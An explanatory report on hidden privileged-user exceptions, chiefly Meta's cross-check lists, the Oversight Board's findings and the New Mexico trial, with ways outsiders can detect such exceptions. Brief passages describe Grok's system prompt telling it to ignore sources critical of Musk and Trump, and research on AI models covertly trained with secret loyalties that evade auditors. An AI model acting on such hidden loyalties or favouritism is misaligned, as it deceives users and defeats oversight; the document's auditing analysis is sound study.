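# Hidden exceptions for privileged users in AI systems, and how outsiders can detect them

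## What a privileged-user exception is and where it can sit

A privileged-user exception is a departure from an operator's stated policy that depends on who the user is rather than what the user did. The stated policy is the set of rules that the operator tells the public its system applies. For example, a social network whose published rules forbid nudity might remove a nude photograph posted by an ordinary user but leave up the same photograph posted by a celebrity, because the network keeps a list of celebrities whose posts its software may not delete. Lenders also have stated policies for loan applications, and AI companies have them for what their chatbots will answer. Software makes many of the individual decisions in all three settings, so an exception can be as small as one more line in a list, and people outside the company have little chance of noticing it.

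Some stated policies allow no exceptions. After the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook shielded prominent accounts, the company replied that it removes content "no matter who posts it, when it breaks our standards" (quoted in Amnesty International's *Facebook's reported use of 'white-list' for high-profile users must trigger regulation*). Other policies name people or professions that are subject to different rules, so anyone looking for hidden exceptions has to read the policy first.

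### The identity-swap criterion

Write a decision as a function D(c, x, u). Here c is the content or request, x is the context and u is the identity of the user. Context covers the caption, the date and also the user's record of earlier violations, since that record consists of things the user did. The value of D is whatever the system does: keep the post, remove it, grant the loan, refuse to answer. An operator applies its policy uniformly if swapping the identity leaves the decision unchanged:

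D(c, x, u) = D(c, x, u′) for all c, all x and all pairs of users u and u′.

If the policy itself mentions identity, the condition needs a small change. Suppose the published rules let only news organisations post war footage. Let r(u) be the facts about a user that the policy names as relevant, here whether the user is a news organisation. The equality then has to hold only between users with r(u) = r(u′). A newspaper's war footage passes this test, but the celebrity's photograph still fails because the rules don't mention celebrities.

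A system can pass this test and still make bad decisions. For example, a filter that deletes every photograph of breast-cancer symptoms, whoever posts it, treats all users alike. Human moderators and AI models sometimes decide the same case differently, so D is better read as a probability. One mismatched pair therefore proves little unless the test is repeated.

The criterion has a precursor in research on discrimination. Kusner and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) that a prediction is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had a protected attribute, such as sex or race, been different. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) illustrates the idea with the question of whether a 27-year-old loan applicant with a 60% chance of approval would have the same chance had the applicant been a woman. Changing only the entry for sex on the form is not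 enough to answer this, because other entries might also have differed had the applicant been a woman. Kusner and colleagues therefore require a causal model of which facts depend on which.

The same two questions arise with famous users, who tend to have more followers and therefore get more views and complaints. A tester can change only the name on the account to learn whether the system uses identity directly, or change everything that follows from fame to learn whether famous people fare differently overall. Privileged-user exceptions mostly concern the first question. However, an operator can write "accounts with more than ten million followers" instead of a list of names and reach nearly the same people. Follower count is therefore best treated as part of u, unless it matters under the stated policy.

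Some unequal outcomes don't depend on the system knowing anyone's identity, so swapping identities can't reveal them. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports that language models used to rank posts favoured topics and styles that some demographic groups produce more than others, before the models received any information about who wrote the posts. This inequality is real, but it is not a privileged-user exception, because the same text would have ranked just as high under another name.

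### Where an exception can enter

*Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021) divides content moderation into six phases: definition, detection, evaluation, enforcement, appeal and education. An operator can insert an exception at nearly every point after the rules are written, and its location determines what traces it leaves.

The first stage is detection, in which software scans posts or other users report them. Kamara and colleagues note that operators may use account information as well as content at this stage, so identity is often already an input. An operator could exclude certain accounts from the scan, or require 99% confidence in a violation to flag their posts and 80% for everyone else's. An exception this early leaves almost no record, because the system never flags the post.

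An exception can also sit between detection and enforcement. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes two mechanisms that act at this point in its 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*. Meta's software first checks each flagged post for a "technical correction", an automatic exception that shields one account from almost all enforcement for one type of violation. If no correction applies, the software checks whether the post qualifies for cross-check, which sends posts by listed accounts to further review before enforcement. A filter that blocks material at upload leaves no room for an exception here, because it detects and enforces in a single step.

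An exception can also apply to the penalties that follow a removal. Platforms commonly count violations as "strikes" and suspend an account after a certain number. An operator can delete a favoured user's post without counting a strike, or allow that user more strikes than others. Someone who checks only whether posts are removed will miss this. When the Oversight Board asked Meta whether listed users received lighter penalties than other users, Meta replied that it had no statistically significant data comparing the two groups. A lender can make a similar exception by setting a lower credit-score cut-off for chosen borrowers.

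Ranking determines how many people see a post that stays up. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, content moderation includes removing, demoting or demonetising rule-breaking posts and suspending accounts. The Act separately defines "recommender systems", which choose and order what users see. A hidden multiplier that raises the ranking of one author's permitted posts is part of the recommender system, so a search through moderation records would not find it.

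Appeals can be unequal even if every earlier step was fair. Kamara and colleagues cite figures for two quarters of 2019 in which users appealed fewer than 1% of the 4.8 billion items Facebook removed, and the company restored 10.1 million items. A user with a named contact inside the company has a much better way to appeal than a user with only a form. The Oversight Board says Meta's "business partners", which include publishers, entertainers and charities, have such contacts.

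Chatbots have a shorter pipeline, in which the operator gives the model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and the model produces an answer. An instruction to give certain customers fuller answers would be the plainest form of privileged-user exception. A documented case from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, worked differently. Fortune (2025) reported that the system prompt of its chatbot Grok contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had acted without asking anyone. Users had spotted the instruction because xAI left Grok's prompts open to inspection.

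Grok's instruction favoured two people under discussion, regardless of who was asking. In the notation above, their names are in c, not u, so a tester has to change the name in the question, since changing the user would reveal nothing. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for research on bias. Most audits examine how a model describes or judges a third party, and a model can pass all of them while giving worse advice to some of its users.

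The last place an exception can sit is the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine its behaviour. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, describe models that advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The definition in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone must have caused this intentionally. The beneficiary may be a user the model recognises, or someone who never uses the system but benefits from its conversations with other people. In either case, the exception isn't written in a list that an employee could leak or in text that a user could find.

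Intention matters here because models also treat users unequally when nobody has asked them to. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) compared how Llama3 and Qwen3 answered users of different identities. In some applications, the answers changed between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. A chatbot can pick up such cues from a name, a dialect, a stated fact or its memory of earlier conversations. Some cues are also legitimately useful. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions being "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm", which signals high status but also indicates what kind of answer would help. A failed identity swap on a chatbot is evidence of unequal treatment, but showing that someone chose it takes further evidence.

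### Exemption, extra review and promotion

An exemption prevents enforcement. A whitelist is a list of accounts exempt from some or all enforcement, and Meta's technical corrections are a narrow version of one. Extra review keeps the rule in force but adds checks before anyone applies it. Promotion gives a user more reach than the ordinary ranking would. The promoted post need not break any rule, and the users whose posts it displaces lose reach.

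Operators defend extra review as a remedy for mistakes. These include false positives, which are enforcement actions against something that broke no rule, and false negatives, which are violations that the system misses or doesn't act on. Meta told the Oversight Board that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, and the Board calculated that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily. No company can have experts review everything at that scale, so it has to choose which cases get extra review.

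However, a second look favours keeping a post up if any reviewer can stop its removal, as was the case with cross-check when the Board examined it. Suppose each reviewer recognises 90% of rule-breaking posts and wrongly condemns 5% of innocent ones, and their errors are independent. A single review leaves up 10% of the rule-breaking posts. If three reviewers must all agree before a post comes down, wrongful removals fall from 5% to 0.05³, about one innocent post in 8,000, but the share of rule-breaking posts that stay up rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Real reviewers differ in skill, and later ones may know more about the context, so the true figures would be different, but each added veto would still make removal less likely for both rule-breaking and innocent posts.

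Delay also matters, because a post under cross-check stays visible while it waits, and Meta told the Board that most views come when content is fresh. Extra review may pass the identity swap if D records only the final verdict, but it fails if D also records how long the post stayed up. Much of the public argument depends on which of these one measures. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* says that reviewers apply the same standards to everyone. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, disputed before a New Mexico jury that the list undercuts Meta's public statements, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem*. The Oversight Board concluded that listed users still got a significant benefit, since their rule-breaking posts stayed up through the hours of peak viewing.

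### Justified exceptions and secret ones

There are decent reasons to treat some users differently. Opponents of a dissident can organise hundreds of people to report harmless posts, and a journalist in a war zone will post images that software mistakes for propaganda. Dissidents and war journalists are wrongly flagged more often than the average user, so identical procedures give them worse results. The Oversight Board accepted lists for such people because it reasoned that the lists serve as a proxy for speech of public importance and do not reward speakers for who they are. It was more reluctant to accept lists for commercial partners, and it wanted repeat rule-breakers excluded from any scheme that delays all enforcement.

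Whether an exception is secret is a separate question from whether it is fair. A company could be honest about an unfair exception, for example by publishing the names of a hundred celebrities whom it never moderates. It could also keep a defensible list of threatened dissidents while falsely telling the public that everyone gets the same treatment. The R Street Institute, a think tank, took roughly this position when it told the Oversight Board that a system based on who the user is has value and is arguably necessary, but that Meta's needed far more transparency.

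Meta's newsworthiness allowance is an example of a disclosed exception. According to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, the company sometimes leaves up posts that may violate its rules if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. The speaker may count in that weighing, but Meta says it presumes nobody's speech to be newsworthy, politicians included. Strictly speaking, the allowance is part of the stated policy rather than a departure from it. Meta reported 69 allowances in the year to June 2023, 9 of them for politicians, and 44 in the year to June 2025, 20 of them for politicians. The politicians' share rose from 13% to 45%. The counts exclude posts that Meta considered and turned down, so they cannot establish favouritism, but an outsider can use them to ask Meta why the share rose.

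Outsiders had much less information about Cross-check. Meta does not confirm whether a given user is on its lists, and the Oversight Board found that people who reported a listed user's post did not learn of the special handling either. Publishing the full lists has drawbacks, and Meta cited its privacy obligations when it declined to give even the Board the names. But a company can disclose an exception without naming everyone it covers. The Board asked Meta to publish the criteria for joining the lists and to visibly mark only certain accounts, including those of state actors, political candidates and business partners.

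### What an outsider can see

Most people who want to check a system have at best black-box access, which lets them send inputs and see outputs but not see code, data or model weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) contrasts this with white-box access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code, deployment details and internal test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, partly because its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice.

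A privileged-user exception breaks that guarantee. The auditor observes D(c, x, u) only for the auditor's own u, and could send a million posts from ordinary accounts without triggering the whitelist. An auditor with black-box access can instead run a paired test, which compares how the system treats the same content or request from two users who differ only in status. This requires the cooperation of someone who has the status. White-box access to a model would not necessarily help, because a whitelist can sit in a separate database that the model never reads. Finding it there takes outside-the-box access or a leak.

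## Meta's cross-check program

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, set up the program in 2013. Its teams drew up lists of accounts, pages and groups whose posts would be especially damaging to remove by mistake. Flagged posts from anything on the lists went into a queue for further review. According to Meta, the teams considered the type of user (such as an elected official or a significant business partner), the number of followers and the subject of the account. Until September 2020, most employees could add entries to the lists. After that, any employee could still propose an entry, but only a designated group could add it.

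The Oversight Board learned of the program in 2021, while it was reviewing Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. Facebook had left cross-check out of its submission and described it only after the Board asked whether Trump's account had been treated differently. In its May 2021 decision, the Board asked Facebook to explain how cross-check worked and to publish the program's error rates alongside those of ordinary enforcement. Four months later, the Wall Street Journal published many more details about the program.

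### The 2021 disclosures

The Journal worked from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had disclosed. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly has a 'secret elite' of users*, the Journal found that the program covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020 and that whitelists made some of them immune from enforcement. The other users' flagged posts were supposed to get further review, but most never did. Posts stayed up until a reviewer ruled against them, so those that were never reviewed were in effect exempt.

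In a 2019 internal review, Facebook employees called the special treatment a "breach of trust", because the favoured users could break the rules "without any consequences", and judged whitelisting "not publicly defensible". So people inside the company knew well before the Trump case that its practice differed from its public rules. Haugen said the company had repeatedly lied to the Oversight Board during that case. The Board put it more mildly, finding that the team responsible for briefing it had "not been fully forthcoming".

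The best-known example concerned Neymar, the Brazilian footballer, who posted intimate imagery of another person on Facebook and Instagram without their consent. The Oversight Board cites the Guardian's report that the video stayed online for over a day and drew 56 million views before Meta removed it. Meta told the Board that a backlog had held up the review. That could explain the delay, but not why Meta only removed Neymar's content when it normally disables an account for this violation. Meta later signed a deal with him to stream games exclusively on Facebook Gaming. The Board mentions the deal but doesn't claim that it was connected to the leniency.

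The Journal also reported that some users had 24 hours to edit or delete a rule-breaking post without penalty. This grace period was a clear exception for privileged users because it did not depend on whether Facebook's first decision was correct.

The number of people the program covered at any one time is uncertain. Meta reports about 660,000 users and entities for 16 October 2021, roughly a ninth of the Journal's number for 2020. The two counts may not measure the same thing, because Meta's includes only those whose place on a list guaranteed them extra review. Meta had also tightened the rules for adding names between the two dates.

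Two weeks after the Journal's story, Facebook asked the Oversight Board for advice on the program. Nick Clegg, then the company's vice president for global affairs, announced the request in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021). He wrote that cross-check guarded against mistaken removals. His examples were activists raising awareness of violence, journalists in conflict zones and other highly visible pages and profiles, and he did not mention advertisers.

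### Who was on the lists

By the time the Board published its opinion, in December 2022, Meta had split the program into two tracks. The list-based track, then called Early Response Secondary Review, guaranteed extra human review to every account on a list. The Oversight Board describes six categories:

- governments and civic figures
- accounts connected with significant world events
- media organisations, businesses, communities and creators, including advertisers
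- accounts against which Meta had often enforced its rules wrongly
- accounts where a mistake could cause Meta legal trouble
- accounts whose content Meta was already reviewing

Meta also considered how senior a manager would have to step in after a mistaken removal. It gave the most severe rating to accounts whose complaints could reach the chief executive or chief operating officer. The Board concluded that a key purpose of the lists was to avoid provoking people who could contact senior executives directly or start a public controversy. A head of government has the power to complain and also says things of public importance, but a large advertiser may have only the power to complain.

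Meta added different kinds of users to its lists in different ways. A dedicated team made sure eligible government officials and organisations were enrolled. For businesses, one criterion was how much they spent or earned across Meta's apps, and Meta says openly that it lists high-value advertisers partly "to protect revenue". Meta told the Board that it had no comprehensive system for deciding which journalists and human rights defenders to list, and relied on employees who knew the local market. One employee could add an entry without anyone else checking it. Most entries lapsed after a year unless Meta renewed them, but those for governments and civic figures had no default expiry date.

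Users in lucrative markets were also overrepresented on the lists. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users, but 20% of listed entities and 42% of the content that went through list-based review. Meta earned about 12 times as much per person there as in Asia-Pacific. These figures don't prove that revenue drove the selection, since an American politician or broadcaster may have a worldwide audience. But one would expect the opposite pattern from a program aimed mainly at dissidents and war reporters.

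### What happened to a flagged post

Before anything else, Meta's software checked whether a technical correction blocked the penalty outright. If none did, and the account was on a list, the post could go through five stages:

1. Software or a moderator decides that the post breaks a rule. For most users Meta would normally remove it at this point.
2. A regional "Market Team" of employees and contractors, who know the language and the local context, looks at the post.
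3. The Early Response Team, which has more expertise in the rules but relies on translations and on the Market Team's notes, looks at it again. This is the first point at which anyone can take the post down.
4. In difficult cases the Early Response Team consults specialists in content policy, along with local public policy, communications and legal staff.
5. On rare occasions senior leadership decides.

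Meta therefore removed a listed user's post only after at least three findings against it, and a single finding in its favour ended the process. The post stayed fully visible throughout, and people could like and share it.

Listed users also had better access to the exceptions in Meta's rules. The Early Response Team can apply the newsworthiness allowance, the "spirit of the policy" allowance (for posts that break the wording of a rule but not its purpose) and rules that require context to judge, but ordinary moderators cannot. According to the Oversight Board, only about 0.01% of the content that Meta had marked for enforcement reached reviewers with these powers through cross-check, while any post by a listed user was guaranteed to reach them before removal. Meta had repeatedly said that the same policies apply to all users, which the Board called misleading.

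Meta aimed to finish the Market Team's review within 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the suspected violation was, but the average time to a final decision was more than five days. It was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta said the posts with long waits were ones it had rated as less harmful, such as possible spam. The Board doubted that this ranking worked reliably, because a post like Neymar's, on an account with more than 100 million followers, should have gone to the front of the queue.

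Meta introduced the other track, General Secondary Review, for some users in 2021 and extended it to everyone in early 2022. The Board understood this to be at least partly a response to criticism of the lists. A program called the cross-check ranker scored each flagged post on the sensitivity of its topic, the severity of the penalty, the probability that the flag was a mistake, the post's likely reach and the sensitivity of the account. High-scoring posts joined a queue for human review. Topic and account carried the most weight, so a user's identity still mattered on a track that was meant to select posts by their content. This track therefore also fails the identity-swap criterion, though by a smaller margin than the lists.

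Market Teams had to review listed users' posts first and spent any remaining time on the ranker's queue. If nobody reviewed a post in the ranker's queue within two to four days, Meta carried out the original penalty. The list-based queue had no time limit, so when reviewers fell behind, listed users' posts stayed up while ordinary users' posts came down. Reviewers found that 70% to 80% of the posts they checked from the ranker's queue broke no rule, and the Board thought it highly likely that many of the posts that timed out broke no rule either.

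Cross-check gave listed users extra protection against Meta's own errors, but not against government requests to remove content. A specialised team could act on those requests immediately, whether or not the user was on a list, so even a listed dissident had no extra protection from them.

When the Board received its briefings, technical corrections were blocking about a thousand enforcement actions a day. Meta says they are meant for narrow cases, such as reputable publishers whose frequent posting sets off the spam filter. But in the past, different teams had exempted the same account from different rules. Meta admitted to the Board that some accounts had escaped a wide variety of penalties as a result, which it called inadvertent. If so, an almost complete exemption can build up without anyone deciding to grant one, and a company that looks only for deliberate favours could miss it.

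### What Meta did not tell the Board

The Oversight Board put 74 questions to Meta, which answered 58 fully, 11 partly and five not at all. Some answers took months. The Board also asked repeatedly for the cross-check list. After almost five months it received a table without names, which gave each entry's type, country and language and noted whether Meta considered it "civic" or a "partner". These labels were too broad to be of much use. "Civic" included both state officials and the candidates running against them, and "partner" included both news organisations and celebrities. For a quarter of the listed Instagram accounts, Meta gave no country, language or label. Meta also did not say how many accounts benefited from technical corrections.

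A more damaging problem was that Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, even though greater accuracy is the program's purpose. The Board had asked for this comparison in May 2021. Instead, Meta judged the program by its "overturn rate", the share of flagged posts that reviewers decide to leave up. A high overturn rate might mean that reviewers are correcting many false positives, or that they are being lenient with important people. To tell the two apart, independent reviewers would need to judge the same posts again, ideally without seeing who wrote them.

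The Board couldn't fill the gap through its own casework either, because in May and June 2022 users couldn't appeal to it over about 35% of the content in the cross-check system.

### Does the false-positive argument justify the lists?

Meta's first defence of cross-check is the scale of its moderation. Even at 99% accuracy, it would make about a million mistakes a day. The 99% is the Board's illustration, and nobody has published the true rate, but any realistic rate would still mean a very large number of mistakes. Meta also gave the Board examples of innocent posts that it tends to remove, including reposts of hate speech that condemn it, news coverage that mentions banned organisations, and photographs taken after a mastectomy. The Board had seen similar mistakes in its own cases, where Meta had deleted an Indigenous artist's post and a news report about the Taliban, and cross-check had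 not prevented either deletion.

Cross-check was very small compared with the problem. Meta said that in late 2021 it did several thousand reviews a day across both tracks. Even if it did 9,000 and every one saved a post that broke no rules, the program would have corrected fewer than one in a hundred of the hypothetical million mistakes. The arithmetic shows that Meta needs some way of catching errors, but not which few thousand posts should get the extra attention.

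A post is a good candidate for extra review if the flag is likely to be wrong and a mistake would do serious harm. Advertising spend is a poor guide to whether a flag is wrong. Some businesses do trigger spam filters because they post quickly, but Meta could list them for their record of wrongful penalties, which is already a separate category. Spending is a better guide to how much a mistake would harm Meta. The company told the Board that it lists business partners to avoid mistakes that would cut them off from customers and hurt Meta's finances and reputation. Mistakenly removing a page with ten million followers would also inconvenience many of those followers, but that is a reason to consider how many people would see a post, which the ranker already factors in.

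The Oversight Board accepted that Meta may protect commercial partners. It objected that Meta presented the program as a human rights measure while business users competed with journalists for the same reviewers. The objection seems right. If Meta had had plenty of reviewers, a list of advertisers would have harmed only people who saw the advertisers' rule-breaking posts. But reviewers were scarce, so each hour spent on an advertiser's post also left one less hour for the ranker's queue, where most posts broke no rules.

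Whether a post should stay up during the review is a separate matter, since Meta could hide it and still give it all five stages. Let q be the probability that the flagged post is innocent, L the loss from hiding an innocent post while it waits, and H the harm from leaving a rule-breaking post visible for the same time. Leaving the post up does less damage on average if

qL > (1 − q)H, that is, if H/L < q/(1 − q).

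Meta's overturn rates for listed users, which give a rough estimate of q, ranged from 30% to 90% over a single year. At 90%, Meta should leave posts up unless a rule-breaking post does more than nine times as much harm as hiding an innocent one. At 30%, the threshold falls to about 0.43 times, so hiding is better even if the rule-breaking post does only half as much harm as hiding an innocent one. One policy for all listed posts cannot suit both rates, and it suits different types of violation even less well, because H is very small for spam and very large for intimate images posted without consent.

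Meta had a reason to prefer leaving posts up. Most views come in the first hours, so hiding an innocent news report for five days is nearly as bad as deleting it. That makes L large in the formula, but the early views make H large too, and a faster decision would reduce both. Meta also gave the Board a less principled reason, saying that it generally put preventing false positives ahead of limiting views of rule-breaking posts "due to the perception of censorship".

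### The recommendations and Meta's answer

The Board made 32 recommendations. In March 2023, according to an update to Clegg's post, Meta said it would carry out 11 fully and 15 partly, was still assessing one and would take no further action on five. These labels somewhat overstate what Meta agreed to do. For example, the Board had asked that at least two people from different teams approve each new entry on a list. Meta marked this "implementing in part", but said involving more of its operations staff would cost too much and offered audits and quality checks instead.

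Meta refused to let users apply for a place on the lists, to make listed users recommit to the rules, to mark some listed accounts publicly and to tell people who report a post that special procedures apply. Its main argument was that attackers who knew which accounts had slower enforcement could try to take them over or post harmful material through them. The Oversight Board had considered this risk and found it manageable. Many people already assume that famous accounts are on the lists, and Meta knows how to give exposed accounts extra protection. The Board had also exempted human rights defenders and others at risk from public marking unless they chose it. Meta's argument has some force for an obscure account that nobody would guess was listed, but very little for a head of state's account.

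The fifth refusal concerned the Board's request that Meta publish how many views rule-breaking posts get while they wait for extra review. This total would measure the program's main harm. Meta replied that it already reports how common rule-breaking content is overall and had no plans to publish this type of data. Security concerns cannot explain the refusal, because the total would not identify anyone.

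The two sides were closer on severe violations. The Board asked Meta not to leave potentially severe violations untouched while they awaited review. Meta answered that it already removed some "extremely high severity" content before review and reduced the visibility of some other content, and that it would look at further options. It also agreed to eliminate the backlog and to try to keep technical corrections from covering very severe violations.

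The Board wanted listed users to lose their place if they repeatedly broke the rules. Meta would use violations only to bring forward an audit, because someone with a bad record can still be the victim of a mistaken removal. The same is true of ordinary users with bad records, but they get no guaranteed review.

### Changes since 2023

Meta renamed the list-based track in April 2024. The announcement gives the new name as "Secondary Sensitive Entity Review", but other Meta pages use "Sensitive Entity Secondary Review", and both use the abbreviation SSR. The new name describes the program better than the old one, since it at least makes clear that the review depends on the account. Users can now fill in a form asking to stay off the list, but Meta won't tell them whether they were ever on it.

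The Oversight Board has reported that Meta cut its "enforcement exemption list" by more than half and cleared the backlogs of posts from listed users. If the queue stays short, clearing the backlogs removes the worst feature of the old system, which was that delays in extra review effectively exempted posts from enforcement. Meta has been slower to change the program's structure. The table compares Meta's answers of March 2023 with the status it gave for the second half of 2025.

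| Recommendation | Answer in March 2023 | Status for late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate human rights lists from business lists | In part | Assessing feasibility, long term |
| Publish clear criteria for the lists | In part | In part, long term |
| Have more than one employee approve additions | In part | In part, long term |
| Send posts of public importance to reviewers who can apply exceptions | In full | In part, long term |
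| Review all entries at least once a year | In part | Complete |
| Use trends in overturn rates to adjust enforcement | In part | Complete |
| Publish regular figures on delays and errors | In part | In part, long term |
| Mark officials', candidates', media and partners' accounts | Declined | No further action |
| Publish views gathered by rule-breaking posts during review | Declined | No further action |

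Meta has moved backwards on two of these. It had partly accepted separating the human rights and business lists, but almost three years later it was still assessing whether to do so. It had also fully committed to getting posts of public importance to reviewers who can apply exceptions, but now commits to this only in part and plans to train more reviewers in the first half of 2026.

"Complete" also needs careful reading. For overturn rates, it means that Meta built an internal dashboard. The Board had wanted persistently low rates to lead to faster or stricter action while a post waits, but Meta rejected this in 2023 because it said past decisions shouldn't prejudice new ones. The change to audits is more substantial. An automated process now finds accounts that Meta listed because of past mistakes but that often break the rules, and sends them to staff who consider removing them from the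 program. This is close to what the Board asked for on repeat offenders.

Meta said that its systems could now produce the main figures on delays and errors, and that it was still validating them. It promised the Board an update in the second half of 2026 on how it would share them. Until Meta publishes them, outsiders have to rely on numbers that the Board obtained in 2022.

They also make it hard to judge how Meta's wider changes to moderation affected cross-check. In January 2025 the company announced that it would stop scanning automatically for less severe violations and wait for a user to report them, a change it later described as a "company-wide shift away from automated detection". Fewer posts will probably enter either track, and the gap between listed and ordinary users will probably shrink, since more of everyone's minor violations now stay up. But relying on reports also gives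 more power to groups that organise mass reporting, which makes a place on the list more valuable to their targets. Meta has published nothing that shows which effect is larger.

One change is better documented. Turner's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2025) says that in March 2025 Meta's cross-check teams asked the Board how they could cover more users. One result was more investment in Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case to several reviewers and goes with the majority. The number of reviewers depends on things like how fast a post is spreading and how much harm it could do. Famous users will meet those conditions more often, but users don't need to be on a list to get the extra review.

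Majority voting also avoids the built-in leniency of cross-check. If the three reviewers from the earlier example, whose errors are independent, decided by majority, they would wrongly remove about 0.7% of innocent posts and leave up about 2.8% of rule-breaking ones. They would leave up 27% of rule-breaking posts if all three had to agree on removal. A single reviewer would do worse than the majority on both counts, at 5% and 10%. Real reviewers often share the same misunderstanding of a rule, so the gain would be smaller in practice. Even so, Meta can reduce false positives without privileging anyone, which weakens the argument that it needs lists to do so.

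Better software could weaken the argument further. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has begun to deploy more advanced AI systems to make enforcement more accurate. For now, it still reserves its most specialised reviewers for highly sensitive content such as activism and journalism. It has also kept the lists, whose size came up again at a trial in New Mexico in 2026.

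## New Mexico v. Meta: a court tests the claim that the rules apply to everyone

In September 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had willfully misled the people of New Mexico about Facebook, including about whether it enforces its rules equally. Most of the trial concerned privacy, because the state had sued in 2021 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm bought data that a personality quiz had harvested from about 87 million Facebook profiles. But the state also claimed that Facebook favoured certain accounts, which brought Meta's cross-check program into the case (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). In October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, its largest fine to date according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026).

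New Mexico also won a child-safety case against Meta in 2026 (No. D-101-CV-2023-02838), which is easy to confuse with the Facebook case. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the child-safety case had a jury trial in February and March and a non-jury trial in May. It ended in judgments totalling $942 million. The Facebook case (No. D-101-CV-2021-00132), in which jurors heard the evidence on cross-check, came before a different judge, Francis Mathew.

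### A case about statements

New Mexico sued under its Unfair Practices Act, arguing that Meta deceived the public by saying it enforced its rules equally when it did not. If Meta had announced from the start that celebrities and advertisers get extra reviews, the same lists would have given the state little to sue over.

The jury also found that Meta had committed unconscionable trade practices. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) explains the term as taking advantage of New Mexicans' lack of knowledge to a grossly unfair degree. This finding therefore also depends on what users did not know, and is not a ruling that the favouritism was unfair in itself.

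Suing over a company's own statements helps a state get around Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for hosting what other people post. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it avoided suing Meta as a publisher in the child-safety case for this reason. The same approach works for Meta's promises about its own conduct, because they are not other people's posts. It also makes the state's case easier to prove. The state could compare what Meta said with what its internal systems did, without having to find two identical posts, one by a footballer and one by an unknown user, that Meta had treated differently.

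The drawback is that a company can satisfy such a law by changing what it says and leaving its lists alone.

Whether Meta's statements were false depends partly on what equal enforcement means. Law360 describes them as declarations that rule-breaking content must come down "without exception". Zuckerberg denied that the list undermines them, and his position is reasonable if they describe the standard that reviewers eventually apply, but much weaker if they describe what happens to posts. Listed users' flagged posts stayed up for days awaiting review, and technical corrections blocked some penalties outright, both of which an ordinary reader would call exceptions.

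### What the jury heard

Much of the testimony did not concern favoured users. A former employee said that executives' anger over the cost had weakened Facebook's investigation of app developers, according to Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*. Law360's *Insider Critiques Of Meta Came From Ignorance, Jury Told* reports that a Meta vice president dismissed internal criticism of the company's data handling as uninformed.

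The main evidence on equal enforcement came from the state's deposition of Zuckerberg, an interview under oath recorded before trial. The state played it in court on 10 September and put it on YouTube the next day. *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 97-minute recording. The state's lawyer first got Zuckerberg to agree that the law should apply equally to everyone, whatever their wealth. She then turned to Facebook's promises of equal enforcement, its whitelist for politicians, and cross-check.

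Zuckerberg said the rules were the same for everyone. He also said he had never seen the cross-check list and did not know many of the details. He was not sure whether Meta had adopted the fixes that the Oversight Board recommended in 2022, which is surprising because Meta publishes the status of each recommendation for anyone to read.

His answers don't prove that he lied, because the head of a large company can sincerely repeat a promise without knowing how employees carry it out. But other people at Facebook did know. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that Judge Mathew found the company kept making its promises after employees had warned that it could not keep them. That finding concerns the 26 deceptive statements as a whole, most of which were not about cross-check, but it fits the internal review of 2019, in which employees had already criticised whitelisting.

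Jurors also heard from Meta's longtime head of content policy. In Law360's *Meta's Slow Content Reviews Not Biggest Concern, Jury Told*, the witness calls leaving some rule-breaking posts up for days during extra review "less of a concern" than wrongly removing an acceptable post by a high-profile account. This policy is defensible for some accounts. If Facebook deletes a broadcaster's accurate report of an attack, many people lose access to it, while a spam link that stays up for two days does little harm. But the argument assumes that how serious a mistake is depends on whose post it is. Meta was entitled to believe that, but the belief is hard to reconcile with telling the public that everyone gets the same enforcement.

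### What the list counts measure

The deposition also revealed that the list held 13,500 US entries in November 2020 and more than 799,000 on 29 August 2025. These figures are hard to compare with those that were already public.

| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | At least 5.8 million | Users in the program, according to the Wall Street Journal; most never got the promised review |
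| November 2020 | 13,500 | US individuals, entities, groups and pages |
| 16 October 2021 | About 660,000 | Users and entities whose place on a list guaranteed extra review, according to Meta |
| 29 August 2025 | More than 799,000 | US individuals, entities, groups and pages |

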